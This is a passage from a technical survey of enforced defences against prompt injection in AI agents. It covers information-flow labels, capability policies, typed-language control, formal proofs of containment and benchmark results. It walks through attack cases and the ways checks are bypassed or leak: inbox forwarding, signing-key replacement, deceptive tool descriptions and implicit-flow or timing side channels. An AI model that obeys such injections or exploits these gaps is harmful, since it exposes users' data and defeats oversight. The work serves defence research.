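FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a planner chooses one call at a time. Narisetty and colleagues explain FIDES through Biba's integrity model from the 1970s, though the FIDES paper by Costa and colleagues doesn't cite Biba. In Biba's model, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to the level of that data, and no program can write to anything above its own level. Under the same rules, an agent that reads an untrusted email loses the authority to take consequential actions.

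Costa and colleagues implement this with labels that have two parts. One part records integrity, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read the data. When two values go into a result, the result gets the lower integrity and only the readers that both values permit. With $\sqcup$ for this combination and letters for people,

$$(\mathbf{T}, \{A,B,C\}) \sqcup (\mathbf{U}, \{B,C,D\}) = (\mathbf{U}, \{B,C\}).$$

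The planner's context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. Each tool call the planner writes inherits that label as a precaution, because code can't determine which parts of the context influenced the call.

Costa and colleagues then give two rules for tool calls. For a call with consequences, the choice of tool and every argument must be trusted:

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\mathbf{T}, \cdot),$$

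where $\ell_f$ is the label on the choice of tool and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments. For a call that sends information, every recipient must be a permitted reader of what the call sends.

If the planner reads the stranger's email directly, its context becomes untrusted and the code blocks it from forwarding the inbox. The code also blocks it from adding the event, as David C's rule about dropping privileges would, so the agent is safe but the task fails.

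FIDES avoids this by replacing a field with an opaque reference if the field's label would lower the label of the context. Other fields, such as a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated, stay visible. The planner also sees an untrusted Boolean for whether there is a meeting request. FIDES adds the Boolean's type to its label, and a policy can accept an untrusted Boolean as a basis for action. The event details go to the calendar tool by reference and keep their own labels.

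The calendar tool's policy now determines whether an outsider can become an attendee. If every argument must be trusted, the code refuses all events whose details come from an email. Costa and colleagues handle meeting requests more leniently, restricting only what may influence the choice of call. Their reader extracts the event details in the format the calendar tool expects, which includes participants, so an outsider named in the email would be invited. To get the result in the trace above, the developer must require trusted attendees but accept an untrusted slot and description. Costa and colleagues describe a similar rule for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body.

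The rule about readers gives a separate reason to refuse the forwarding, since the stranger isn't a permitted reader of the user's other mail. It wouldn't stop the agent from inviting the stranger to the event he proposed, because he wrote the text the invitation would contain and so is allowed to read it.

Neither rule depends on what the user asked for. In a trusted context, FIDES would let the planner send a message unrelated to the task, provided the recipients may read it. A policy derived from the request would refuse that message, so it helps against ordinary model errors as well as attacks. Under default deny, a forgotten label should count as untrusted, but according to Narisetty and colleagues, it counts as trusted in the deployed form of FIDES.

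### Rules on names and arguments

Progent doesn't track origins at all. Its rules allow or forbid calls to a named tool under conditions on the arguments, such as comparisons, text patterns and list lengths. In simplified notation, two rules would cover the running example:

```
allow read_email when message == selected_email
allow add_event  when calendar == own_calendar and attendees.length == 0
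```

Code checks any forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks a call that matches neither. With these two rules, all four attempts end as they did in the trace. But people can also add generic rules that apply to every task. For one of their benchmarks, Shi and colleagues used generic rules to permit read-only tools they considered non-sensitive. If those tools included the mail-reading tool, the planner could read the rest of the inbox, and the code would stop it only when it tried to send the contents to the stranger.

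A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and the tool definitions, but some requests don't contain enough information for this. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At the start, the rules can permit only a search for that email. After reading the list, the agent has to summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack, which requires permissions for actions that weren't in the request. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox, so the legitimate and malicious reasons for more permissions both arrive by email.

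Progent therefore lets the policy change during the run. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If it might, the model proposes a new policy, this time with the tool's output in front of it, so an injection can influence the proposal. Code then checks whether the new policy $P'$ allows only calls that the old policy $P$ already allowed:

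$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows. An SMT solver does the comparison. This is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula, and here it looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't. If no such call exists, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another counts as an expansion, because the new policy allows a message that the old one refused.

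Approval can come from a person, fixed rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that injected text in a tool's output may lead Progent to relax its own rules. That is right if the system accepts every expansion, as it did in Shi and colleagues' main experiments to simulate a careless user. If the system rejects every expansion, an injected update can't add a permission, but the agent also can't finish Alice's list.

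### What the 2026 designs change

A user's request often says where to find a value the agent needs instead of giving the value itself. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds its policies around this. Suppose the user asks the agent to add the meeting from Alice's email and invite everyone she lists. Before the agent reads anything, a language model called the router reads the request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. Here it could permit attendees who appear in the request or in a message from Alice. The mail system's authentication shows which messages are hers, so a stranger can't add attendees by signing an email with her name.

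Whenever the agent tries to change something, code checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a source allowed by the rule for that value. Every item in a list must pass this check, which prevents an attacker from adding a name to a list of genuine attendees.

Besides the request and the user's account identity, ROPE can accept authenticated sources that the request names and protected records of the user's own actions, such as completed orders. Ma and colleagues stress that authentication isn't sufficient, because a signed advertisement has a verified sender even though the user never asked the agent to rely on it. The running example is harder because the user did select the stranger's email. If the router treated that email as a named source of attendees and the mail system had authenticated its sender, the stranger could invite anyone.

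ROPE's rules stay fixed throughout the task, but the set of accepted texts grows as the agent reads more. The agent can also call tools in any order. Because ROPE mostly checks values rather than granting access to tools, an injection could presumably trigger an unwanted call whose sensitive values all come from accepted sources. One type of rule prevents this for a particular action by accepting no values for it.

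CapLite is much stricter about values. Any argument that determines whom or what a write affects must exactly match a value in the user's request. If the value appears only in a tool's output, the agent has to ask the user to confirm it.

CapLite uses fixed rules, not a model, to decide which arguments need a match. The rules classify each tool from its schema, using the first verbs in its name and description. Verbs such as "get" and "search" indicate a read-only tool, while "send" or "pay" indicates a write tool. If the rules can't classify a tool, the code blocks it. Every argument of a write tool needs a match unless the schema marks it as free text, a date or time, or a fixed choice. A web address needs a match even in a read-only tool, because merely fetching an address that an attacker chose can do harm.

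The planner must also commit to all its writes before any model reads a tool result, and no later step can add one. For the meeting request, it would commit to adding one event and leave the time blank for another step to fill in from the email. But CapLite can't branch on what the agent reads, so it has no proper way to carry out the "if" in the user's request. If the email were a newsletter with no date, the time would stay blank and the code would refuse the call, but if it announced a sale on Friday, the sale might well be added to the calendar.

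ToolFence addresses a different problem: a policy written at the start may leave out a step. For example, an agent asked to attach a certain file to a reply might have to search a cloud drive for it. A permission in ToolFence specifies the tool, its effect, where its arguments may come from, the stage of the task and a budget. With a budget of one payment, an attacker can't repeat a legitimate payment.

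ToolFence tracks these permissions with a Petri net, a model in which a step can occur only when the tokens it requires are present. Tool output can't create the tokens that grant permission. If a permission is missing, a separate language model reviews the proposed call and can add the permission without asking the user. This reviewer is isolated from the agent, which should limit an attacker's influence on it. Some influence probably remains, because the agent proposing the call may already be following an injection.

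A single policy for a whole task can also be too broad when several agents share the work. Bouras and colleagues describe a coding task in which one agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. In the test output, an attacker plants an instruction to replace a signing key with the attacker's own. Editing source files is part of the task, so a policy that applies to every agent would permit the replacement. CapScope gives each agent its own permissions, and the agent that reads the test output has no permission to edit source files.

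In CapScope, a model first predicts which files and commands the task will require. It reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. Code turns the prediction into an upper limit on the permissions given to each agent that receives a subtask. This design resembles the capabilities of Dennis and Van Horn more closely than CaMeL's tags do. Bouras and colleagues still describe CapScope as a reference monitor, because the model refers to files by name and a table outside the model determines which requests are allowed. They also recommend a sandbox, since a permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains.

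*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs two checks on every tool call. One compares the call's effects with permissions compiled from the user's authenticated request. The other maps how data has moved between tools and looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect. Before these checks, PACE freezes the call's arguments so the agent can't get one value approved and then run the call with another.

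The guarantees in the PACE paper apply to a strict version that keeps every block made by the path check. All the experiments used another version, which can restore a blocked call if the effect check approves it. This can help with the meeting request, where the event's time comes from an untrusted email. If the developer classed new events as unsafe, the strict version would block the event the user asked for, but the evaluated version could allow it.

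### Who writes the policy

The eight systems differ in who writes the policy, whether it can become more permissive during a run, and how much of the agent its developers have to rebuild.

| System | Who writes the policy | Can it widen during a run? | Must developers rebuild the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Developers write the data-flow rules and the planner writes the program | No, but the planner can rewrite a program that fails | Yes |
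| FIDES | Developers | No | Yes, with a new planner |
| Progent | A model, from the request, plus optional rules from people | Yes, with approval, which can be automatic | No |
| ROPE | Developers set defaults for sensitive arguments and a model adapts them to the request | The rules stay fixed, but the accepted texts grow | No, but it needs reliable data on origins |
| ToolFence | A model, from the request and the host's rules | Yes, if a reviewing model agrees | No |
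| PACE | The system compiles permissions from the request and developers describe each tool's effects | No, but the evaluated version can restore blocked calls | No, but every tool needs a description of its effects |
| CapScope | A model, from the request and file names, with validation by code | Only if the user approves | No, if the host can block calls |
| CapLite | Fixed rules applied to tool schemas | Only for values the user confirms | Yes |

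An enforced check is only as good as its policy. Suppose the model that writes the policy for the meeting request grants unrestricted reading and sending in case the agent needs them. The code will then forward the inbox to the stranger without violating any rule.

Xu and colleagues tested how often models make such mistakes by running four defences on 15 open-weight models, with each model writing its own rules. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the models. They were also too strict in places, so agents using them completed fewer ordinary tasks than undefended agents. Two other defences, IPIGuard and DRIFT, have the model write a plan of tool calls or a list of constraints. Attacks got through on 13 models with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. CaMeL usually failed more safely. Few attacks succeeded, but on one model 68 percent of runs ended without a working program.

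Larger models didn't write noticeably better policies. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks on agents using Progent succeeded more often as model size increased from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to inject and that their policies don't make up for it. However, 13 of the 15 models had at most 12 billion parameters, and each model performed every role in its own defence. The result is a good reason not to let a small agent write its own permissions, but it is weaker evidence against having a large commercial model write them, as Shi and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

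CapLite does this job with fixed rules instead of the model, but the rules still depend on the tool descriptions, which Xu and colleagues assume are trustworthy. If an attacker supplied a tool that deletes files and gave it a name and description beginning with "get", CapLite would classify it as read-only. In the PACE paper, Li and colleagues use the term *trust inversion* for cases where an attacker controls the material used to decide what to trust. Developers who install tools from strangers therefore need to review the descriptions before any of these systems can rely on them.

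People can also write or approve policies, but they may not read them carefully. Li and colleagues, who designed ToolFence, note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Progent reduces the number of prompts by applying narrower policies automatically. In one benchmark, only 6 percent of its policy updates expanded access and therefore needed approval. Users may pay more attention when there are fewer prompts, but they still have to work out whether the task or an injection prompted a request for broader access.

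Narisetty and colleagues say the problem of adding capability checks to existing agents has been solved, at least in prototype, and cite Progent's proxy mode. In this mode, the user routes the agent's model and tool connections through Progent without changing the agent's code. However, the proxy can't check built-in tools that don't use those connections, which might include the agent's command line. Progent's library mode also covers built-in tools, but the developer has to change a few lines of the agent's code.

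Checking origins usually takes more work than checking names and values. CaMeL needs its interpreter, and FIDES needs a planner that handles labels. ROPE can leave the agent unchanged, but only if the mail system, the calendar and every other service supply reliable information about who wrote what.

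## What can be proved about containment

Designs that track origins require the most work from developers, and their main attraction is that their security properties can be proved. A proof can cover every email a stranger could write, not just the attacks tried in a benchmark, provided that its definition of security matches what the user cares about and its assumptions hold.

### Noninterference

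Goguen and Meseguer introduced the classical definition, *noninterference*, in 1982. Applied to prompt injection, it requires that changing the untrusted input never changes the agent's protected actions. Let $t$ stand for everything trusted, including the user's request, the user's own data and the model's random choices, and let $u$ stand for the untrusted content. Let $P(t,u)$ be the sequence of protected tool calls the agent makes, with their arguments. Noninterference then means

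$$P(t,u) = P(t,u') \quad \text{for all } t,\,u,\,u'.$$

Such an agent makes the same protected calls after reading an attacker's email as it would after reading a blank one.

The calendar agent can't satisfy this condition if adding an event is a protected action. Let $u$ be an email that proposes a meeting on Friday at three, and let $u'$ be a newsletter. The user wants one event added for the email and none for the newsletter, so any agent that does what the user wants will produce two different sequences of protected actions.

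Noninterference still holds if only sending mail and reading other messages are protected, because the default-deny policy for this request then makes the sequence empty for every email. The calendar call satisfies a weaker condition. Let $e(u)$ be the slot value that the envelope delivers to the planner. If the planner receives nothing else that depends on the email, then $P(t,u) = P(t,u')$ whenever $e(u) = e(u')$, ignoring the description, which is passed by reference. The email can therefore select among at most 64 courses of action. But the condition doesn't require $e(u)$ to be the slot the email proposed.

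Noninterference can also protect secrets, by requiring that changes to the user's private data not change what an outsider observes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* rejects this version as too strict for useful agents. An assistant that tells correspondents when its user is free violates it even when there is no attack.

### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee instead

FIDES comes close to noninterference for any tool whose policy requires trusted inputs, because the planner can call such a tool only while its context is trusted. If a developer lets an untrusted Boolean from an email, such as "is there a meeting request?", trigger the calendar tool, that tool loses this guarantee, and the email can influence the choice of call, though only through one bit.

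*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* classifies the guarantee from FIDES's rule about permitted readers as *explicit secrecy*. Explicit secrecy covers information in the values an agent sends, but not what an outsider can infer from which message the agent chooses to send.

CaMeL guarantees that the email can't add a call to the planner's program, though it can still influence branches and values within the data-flow rules. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, CaMeL's designers argued for its security from the design but didn't prove it. Formal proofs exist for related systems. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) credits *The LLMbda Calculus* with proving noninterference for its language.

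FIDES's guarantee depends on correct labels for everything the agent reads and a suitable policy for every tool. CaMeL's guarantee also requires a correct interpreter and a user request that contains no text from an attacker. Neither guarantee rules out a false meeting time.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Suppose the user also asks the agent to reply to the email, accepting the proposed slot if it is free and declining otherwise. A stranger who proposes Friday at three and is refused learns that the user is busy then. No injection has occurred, and the user asked for this reply, so a useful definition of security has to permit this disclosure.

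*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares the agent with a *reference agent*. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same enforced checks, but its model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is *relatively secure* if an injection doesn't let the attacker tell apart any two possible versions of the user's data that he couldn't tell apart using the reference agent.

To state this more precisely, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two possible states of the user's private data, and let $a$ be the content the attacker sends. For an agent $A$, let $\mathrm{Obs}_A(s,a)$ be what the attacker then observes. The pairs he can tell apart are

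$$\mathrm{Leak}(A) = \{(s_1,s_2) : \mathrm{Obs}_A(s_1,a) \neq \mathrm{Obs}_A(s_2,a) \text{ for some } a\}.$$

Leaving out some technical conditions, relative security requires

$$\mathrm{Leak}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \mathrm{Leak}(\text{reference agent}).$$

If two calendars differ only in whether Friday at three is free, the attacker can tell them apart with an honest invitation, so an injection that reveals the same fact adds nothing. If two calendars have the same free slots but different meeting titles, the reference agent gives the same replies for both, whatever the attacker proposes. If an injection then makes the real agent include a title in its reply, the real agent isn't relatively secure. The developer doesn't have to write a separate policy on what the agent may disclose, because the plan already determines what the reference agent reveals.

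The definition permits some large leaks because it compares possibilities only two at a time. For any two calendars with different free slots, some honest invitation distinguishes them. An injection that makes the agent reveal all 63 slots in one reply therefore counts as relatively secure, even though an honest invitation reveals only one slot. The paper's own example is an agent that tells a correspondent whether he has guessed a secret correctly. An injection could make this agent disclose the entire secret and still satisfy the definition.

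A stricter version, *uniform* relative security, fixes this by requiring a rule that maps each attacker input to an input for the reference agent and doesn't depend on the secrets. No single honest invitation reveals all 63 slots, so the full disclosure fails the stricter test. This seems the better definition for most purposes, since a user who agrees to answer one question hasn't agreed to answer all of them at once.

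Both versions cover only leaks, so an injection that deletes a meeting without revealing anything violates neither. They also apply only to agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted content, as CaMeL does. An agent whose model chooses each call as it goes has no fixed plan for a reference agent to run, so the results don't apply to Progent's ordinary loop. An agent that refuses every call counts as relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether an agent can do its job.

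### Which defences pass

The study gives verdicts on 25 small agents, with proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine. AI models helped write the proofs, but that matters little for their validity because Isabelle checked them. A greater risk is that a definition doesn't match the intended idea, which only people can check. The table shows the verdicts most relevant to containment.

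| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text and asking the model not to obey it | Leaks | A worst-case model can obey marked text too |
| Revoking the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure | The check refuses every injected message |
| Revoking it after the agent has read the email and then a secret | Leaks | An injected message can go out before the revocation |
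| Asking the user to approve the next use of a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use the approval first |
| Asking the user to approve the exact message | Secure, except through timing | Only the approved text can go out |
| Dual LLM without provenance labels | Leaks | The reader can put private notes in its answer |
| Dual LLM with labels like CaMeL's | Secure | The check refuses any reply based on private notes, including an honest one |
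| The same labels, with a plan that branches on the reader's answer | Leaks | The choice of branch reveals information |

The conclusion about marking applies to advisory labels and assumes the worst case. If the model reliably follows the marking, the agent is secure, but the proof can't show that a real model does so.

The broadest positive result is the *fence theorem*. Suppose that, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, code revokes every tool an injection could call and never restores them during the run. Then any plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages, even if the model doesn't cooperate. The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single call, and that neither a secret nor an earlier refusal affects when the model obeys.

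In the running example, code could revoke the reading and sending tools once the agent has read the email. But the calendar tool has to stay available, so the theorem doesn't cover injections that call it. If the user also wants a reply, the fence blocks it. Requiring approval of the exact message works better here because an injected call can send only what the user has already approved. This approach has a small timing leak. If a private value happens to equal the approved reply, an injected call can send it one step early, and an attacker who measures timing can detect this.

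A separate result supports typed envelopes. If nothing in the planner's context can act as an instruction, relative security holds for every plan and every set of checks. The paper suggests a typed interface with a fixed schema as one way to meet this condition. The condition depends on the planner too, because a model that treats "Friday 15:00" as a command would violate it whatever the schema. The result also assumes that a trusted component cleans the text. An injected reader can still return a wrong value that reveals a secret, as the verdicts on the Dual LLM pattern show.

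Developers can't safely judge these controls one at a time. An agent may be secure if it can either read the inbox or fetch web pages, but leak if it can do both. Removing a tool can also change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan includes sending a secret to a correspondent, and an injection can reveal the same secret through a web request. The injection reveals nothing new as long as the planned message is sent. If the developer blocks the sending tool but leaves the web tool available, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the injected request becomes a new leak.

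### Information in branches, errors and refusals

The last row of the table is an *implicit flow*, where information leaks through the agent's choices rather than the values it sends. In the earlier example, the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the reader's answer. The label check permits both messages because neither contains private data. Explicit secrecy allows this leak even though it forbids an honest reply that contains the user's calendar.

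Leaking one bit may not matter much, but a stranger can send more emails and learn another bit from each. A six-digit reset code has a million possible values, so twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. This attack works only if the reader sees the code and the stranger's email together, and the calendar agent's reader does not.

Errors can carry information in the same way. Suppose a program sends the stranger an acknowledgement unless a private value has an unexpected form, which makes the program stop with an error. The stranger can learn about the value from the missing acknowledgement, even if he never sees the error message.

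Refusals can also leak information. In one of the study's examples, the agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter page. An injection makes it request the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. The code correctly refuses the forbidden request, but an attacker who can tell whether the newsletter request went out learns the bit. The study's basic attacker model misses this leak because it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages. A "secure" verdict under that model therefore doesn't rule out leaks through the number of messages.

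CaMeL's designers found similar side channels in their own system. CaMeL's strict mode also labels a value with the conditions that controlled its computation, which should prevent the leak through the choice of constant. The study models only the normal mode and leaves the strict one for future work. When Zhou and colleagues ran both modes on a set of workplace messaging tasks, the completion rates stayed within 4 percent of each other. However, CaMeL completed at most six of the 21 ordinary tasks with its policies on, so the extra labels had little room to lower the rate.

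### Rejecting an action before it runs

The designs so far check each call when the agent makes it. In language-based agent control, which Zhou and colleagues propose, the model instead writes its action as a program in a typed language, and the compiler must accept the entire program before any of it runs. Their implementation, ELBA, uses Haskell, where a program's type records what it may do to the outside world. For the meeting request, a developer could define a type of program with only two operations, reading the selected email and adding an event. The compiler would reject a program that also sent mail, because it would have the wrong type.

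Types can also record where a value came from. In one case study, an agent compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The tool that writes entries accepts only a special type of record, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can create one. The agent can sort and filter these records but can't make one up. Across 100 tasks, none of the 925 citations it wrote contained a false author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. A calendar tool could use the same technique to accept attendees only from the user's address book.

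The central theorem shows that any property the language guarantees for every well-typed program still holds when the program calls language models, provided that the type checker approves each piece of generated code before it runs. The proof replaces each model call with an ordinary function that obtains code, checks it and runs it. The result is an ordinary program, so the language's existing guarantee applies. The proof makes no assumption about what code the model writes, so it covers a model under an attacker's control.

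ELBA does some checks while the program runs. For information-flow control it uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a current label summarising everything the program has read. If the program has read untrusted data and then tries an action that requires trusted data, LIO stops it with an error. This label also covers the program's later choices, since a program can't branch on a value without reading it. The theorem describes programs by their sequence of tool calls, so it doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from timing.

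Zhou and colleagues tested the policies on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads. The models resisted all the ordinary attacks even without policies, so the researchers altered ELBA to give any subagent that received an injection the attacker's text as its entire prompt. Between 16 and 42 percent of these forced injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 735 attempts on each of four models. The benchmark scored 29 of those attempts as successes, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that they had fetched a fixed web address and leaked nothing. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and task completion under attack fell from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent.

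*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) applies a similar idea in Scala. The agent writes code for a particular point in a larger program, and the compiler checks it as if a developer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and tools in scope at that point, so the scope determines the agent's permissions. An optional feature, capture checking, also tracks which capabilities a value carries, so code given temporary access to a file can't keep that access by returning a function that would read the file later.

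LACUNA's compiler accepts or rejects each action as a whole. In one example, the model's code first subtracts 50 from an account balance and then returns text where the program expects a number. An ordinary interpreter might change the balance before it reached the error. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays the same.

The compiler doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one. If the sending tool and the inbox are both in scope, code that forwards the inbox can still pass the type check. Generated code can also get around the types by looking up functions by name at runtime or starting an outside program, so Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler mode that forbids both. In their AgentDojo tests with two older models, 7 of 949 injections succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini. They say these successes are consistent with the limits of their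 guarantee, since an attacker can still misuse a capability that the task needs.

Writing typed code also makes the agent's job harder. On a customer-service benchmark, a DeepSeek model solved 76 percent of tasks with LACUNA and 90 percent with ordinary tool calls. The paper describes these results as on par, which understates the 14-point gap.

A guarantee about which tools an agent uses can also be weaker than it sounds. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) defines *capability containment* to mean that every capability appearing in a run belongs to a set $D$ declared in advance. It derives a limit of $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits on what an injected model can leak per tool call, but this limit counts only the choice of capability, not the call's arguments. A single permitted call to an email tool could therefore leak the whole inbox in its message body.

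### What every proof assumes

These proofs cover how code handles provenance labels, but containment also depends on the labels being assigned correctly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* requires that attackers can't write to any source the agent trusts, and notes that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't meet this requirement. The label also has to stay with the text for as long as the agent keeps it. If an agent carries a memory of an untrusted email into a new session, it can't treat that session as trusted.

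The user's request must be trustworthy as well, including any text the user has pasted into it.

Complete mediation means that every tool call must go through the checks. For some of the results, every read of untrusted content must too. If an agent issues several calls at once, the code must still decide on them in some order. Displaying the agent's reply can break this assumption. If the reply contains a remote image, the program displaying it may fetch the image and send information to an outside server without any tool call.

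Finally, the policy has to permit only what the user wants. Relative security uses the plan as its standard, so it still depends on the planner to include only steps the user wants. If the planner needlessly includes a step that emails the user's notes to the stranger, the reference agent sends them too, and the disclosure satisfies the definition.

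## Benchmark results against fixed attacks

Benchmarks run agents on simulated tasks with planted injections. They measure how often a model writes a bad policy for an ordinary request and how many tasks an agent can still finish with a check in place, neither of which the proofs show. Most published results use fixed attacks, so they are better evidence about usefulness and overhead than about security.

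### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Most of the enforced checks described above have a score on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel service, with 97 user tasks and 74 tools in total. The agent runs its ordinary loop, and its tool calls change the simulated data. For example, a payment adds a transaction to the bank's records.

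Each application also has a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The simulated data has marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. For each security case, the benchmark combines one user task with one goal from the same application, wraps the goal in a stock template and inserts it where the agent should come across it during the task. The usual template, "important instructions", makes the goal look like a high-priority message. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the original release had 629 cases across the four applications. Version 1.2.2 has the same 97 tasks but more goals, for a total of 949 cases.

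When a run ends, code inspects the simulated data and, for some tasks, the agent's answer. For the meeting request, such a check would look for the right event in the calendar and for any sign that the inbox had been sent to the stranger. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect security score, so this rate means little without a measure of utility. The benchmark measures utility both on clean tasks and with the injections present.

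Agent Security Bench, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues published in 2025, covers ten application scenarios and a wider range of attacks than AgentDojo. Some attacks plant instructions in tool output, as AgentDojo's do, while others target the system prompt, the agent's memory or its planning.

### What the designers report

In 2025, Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on Agent Security Bench. The CaMeL paper, also from 2025, reported that the system completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. Both teams mainly used large commercial models.

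The 2026 systems are mostly designed to keep that level of security without CaMeL's losses in utility and speed. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with six attack templates and averaged the results. With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to zero, while completion of clean tasks fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. CaMeL also stopped every attack in this test but completed 43.1 percent of clean tasks. On a part of Agent Security Bench with injected tool output and poisoned memory, ToolFence cut attack success from 40.2 to 4.2 percent.

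Most of ToolFence's security comes from checking argument values. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, removing that check raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Removing the model that reviews missing permissions barely affected security but reduced task completion under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent, lower than with no defence. ToolFence's runs took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent's, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. Its low token count excludes the models that write and review the agent's permissions.

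ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread an instruction over several records so that the harmful step looks like part of the workflow. An automated attacker refined these attacks beforehand, but they stay fixed during the test. On workspace tasks with Qwen3-max, 29.4 percent of attacks succeeded, down from 76.3 percent without a defence. Li and colleagues suspect that the reviewing model sometimes grants overly broad permissions.

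When Ma and colleagues ran ROPE on AgentLAB's banking, Slack and travel cases, no attack succeeded with any of three agent models. The applications differ, so the results can't be used to rank the two systems. A plausible reason for ROPE's score is that splitting an instruction over several records doesn't change where an attacker's account number came from.

Ma and colleagues report ROPE's main results on AgentDyn, a later benchmark whose tasks depend more on outside content. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 49.6 to 0.3 percent and clean completion from 46.7 to 36.7 percent. They also examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE across AgentDojo, AgentDyn and every model they tried. In 23 cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involves no tool call. In 21, harmful content went to a legitimate destination, such as a phishing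 link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write. None of these cases violates ROPE's guarantee, which covers only the origin of the values it guards. In the running example, a misleading event description would get through much as the phishing link did.

PACE's numbers look worse partly because Li and colleagues report the most successful group of attacks for each model instead of an average. On AgentDojo with gpt-5.6-luna, that group succeeded every time against the undefended agent and 8.1 percent of the time against PACE. Task completion fell from 73.8 to 72.1 percent. On Agent Security Bench, PACE reduced the corresponding attack success rate from 81.1 to 8.8 percent.

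In a smaller set of cases with a Qwen model, either of PACE's two checks alone stopped every AgentDojo attack. The check on data paths cut task completion from 76.8 to 13.6 percent, while the check on permitted effects cut it to 64.6 percent. Comparing each call with what the user had authorised was enough to stop these attacks, and tracing data paths mostly blocked legitimate work.

The same paper reports that the most successful group of AgentDojo attacks against CaMeL worked 36.1 percent of the time with gpt-5.6-luna, although CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack in the ToolFence tests. Reporting the most successful group explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Each team adapted CaMeL to its own test software, and a missing policy or a call that bypasses the interpreter could produce a success rate this high.

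FIDES did even worse in the PACE experiments on WASP, a web-browsing benchmark. With gpt-5.6-luna, attacks succeeded 23.8 percent of the time against FIDES and 4.8 percent of the time without any defence. FIDES also completed 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 86.9 percent without a defence, and with the Qwen model it completed none. A check that only blocks calls shouldn't make attacks more successful, so these results probably reflect how FIDES's special planner handled web pages. They are poor evidence of how FIDES would perform on the email and calendar tasks that Costa and colleagues use as examples.

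Bouras and colleagues instead tested CapScope on their own coding tasks. They used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and planted an instruction in one of five places, such as the README or the test output. The instruction asked for something that might be normal in another project, such as running a local utility. They tested each combination three times with qwen3.5-flash, for 75 runs per condition. The agents carried out the injected action in 47 runs with no policy and in 46 with a fixed list of forbidden operations, which didn't include any of the injected actions. A policy written for the task but shared by all the agents reduced the number to 33, and CapScope's separate permissions for each agent reduced it to 3.

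The model proposed the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the check rather than the model's caution. Agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 72 with no policy, but the average run took 316 seconds with CapScope, up from 145. Agents spent some of the extra time repeatedly requesting actions that the code had refused.

### Five defences on fifteen models

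Each defence's designers used different models, attacks and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues ran Progent, IPIGuard, DRIFT, CaMeL and their own CapLite on the same 15 open-weight models and the same AgentDojo cases, with the "important instructions" template. They scored attack success on 929 of the 949 cases, or 13,935 attempts against each defence across the 15 models. The other 20 cases only required the agent to include a sentence in its answer, which CapLite doesn't try to prevent.

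The starred rows in the table are averages from this comparison. Each arrow leads from the undefended agent to the defended one.

| Defence | Agent model and test | Attack success (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Cost relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
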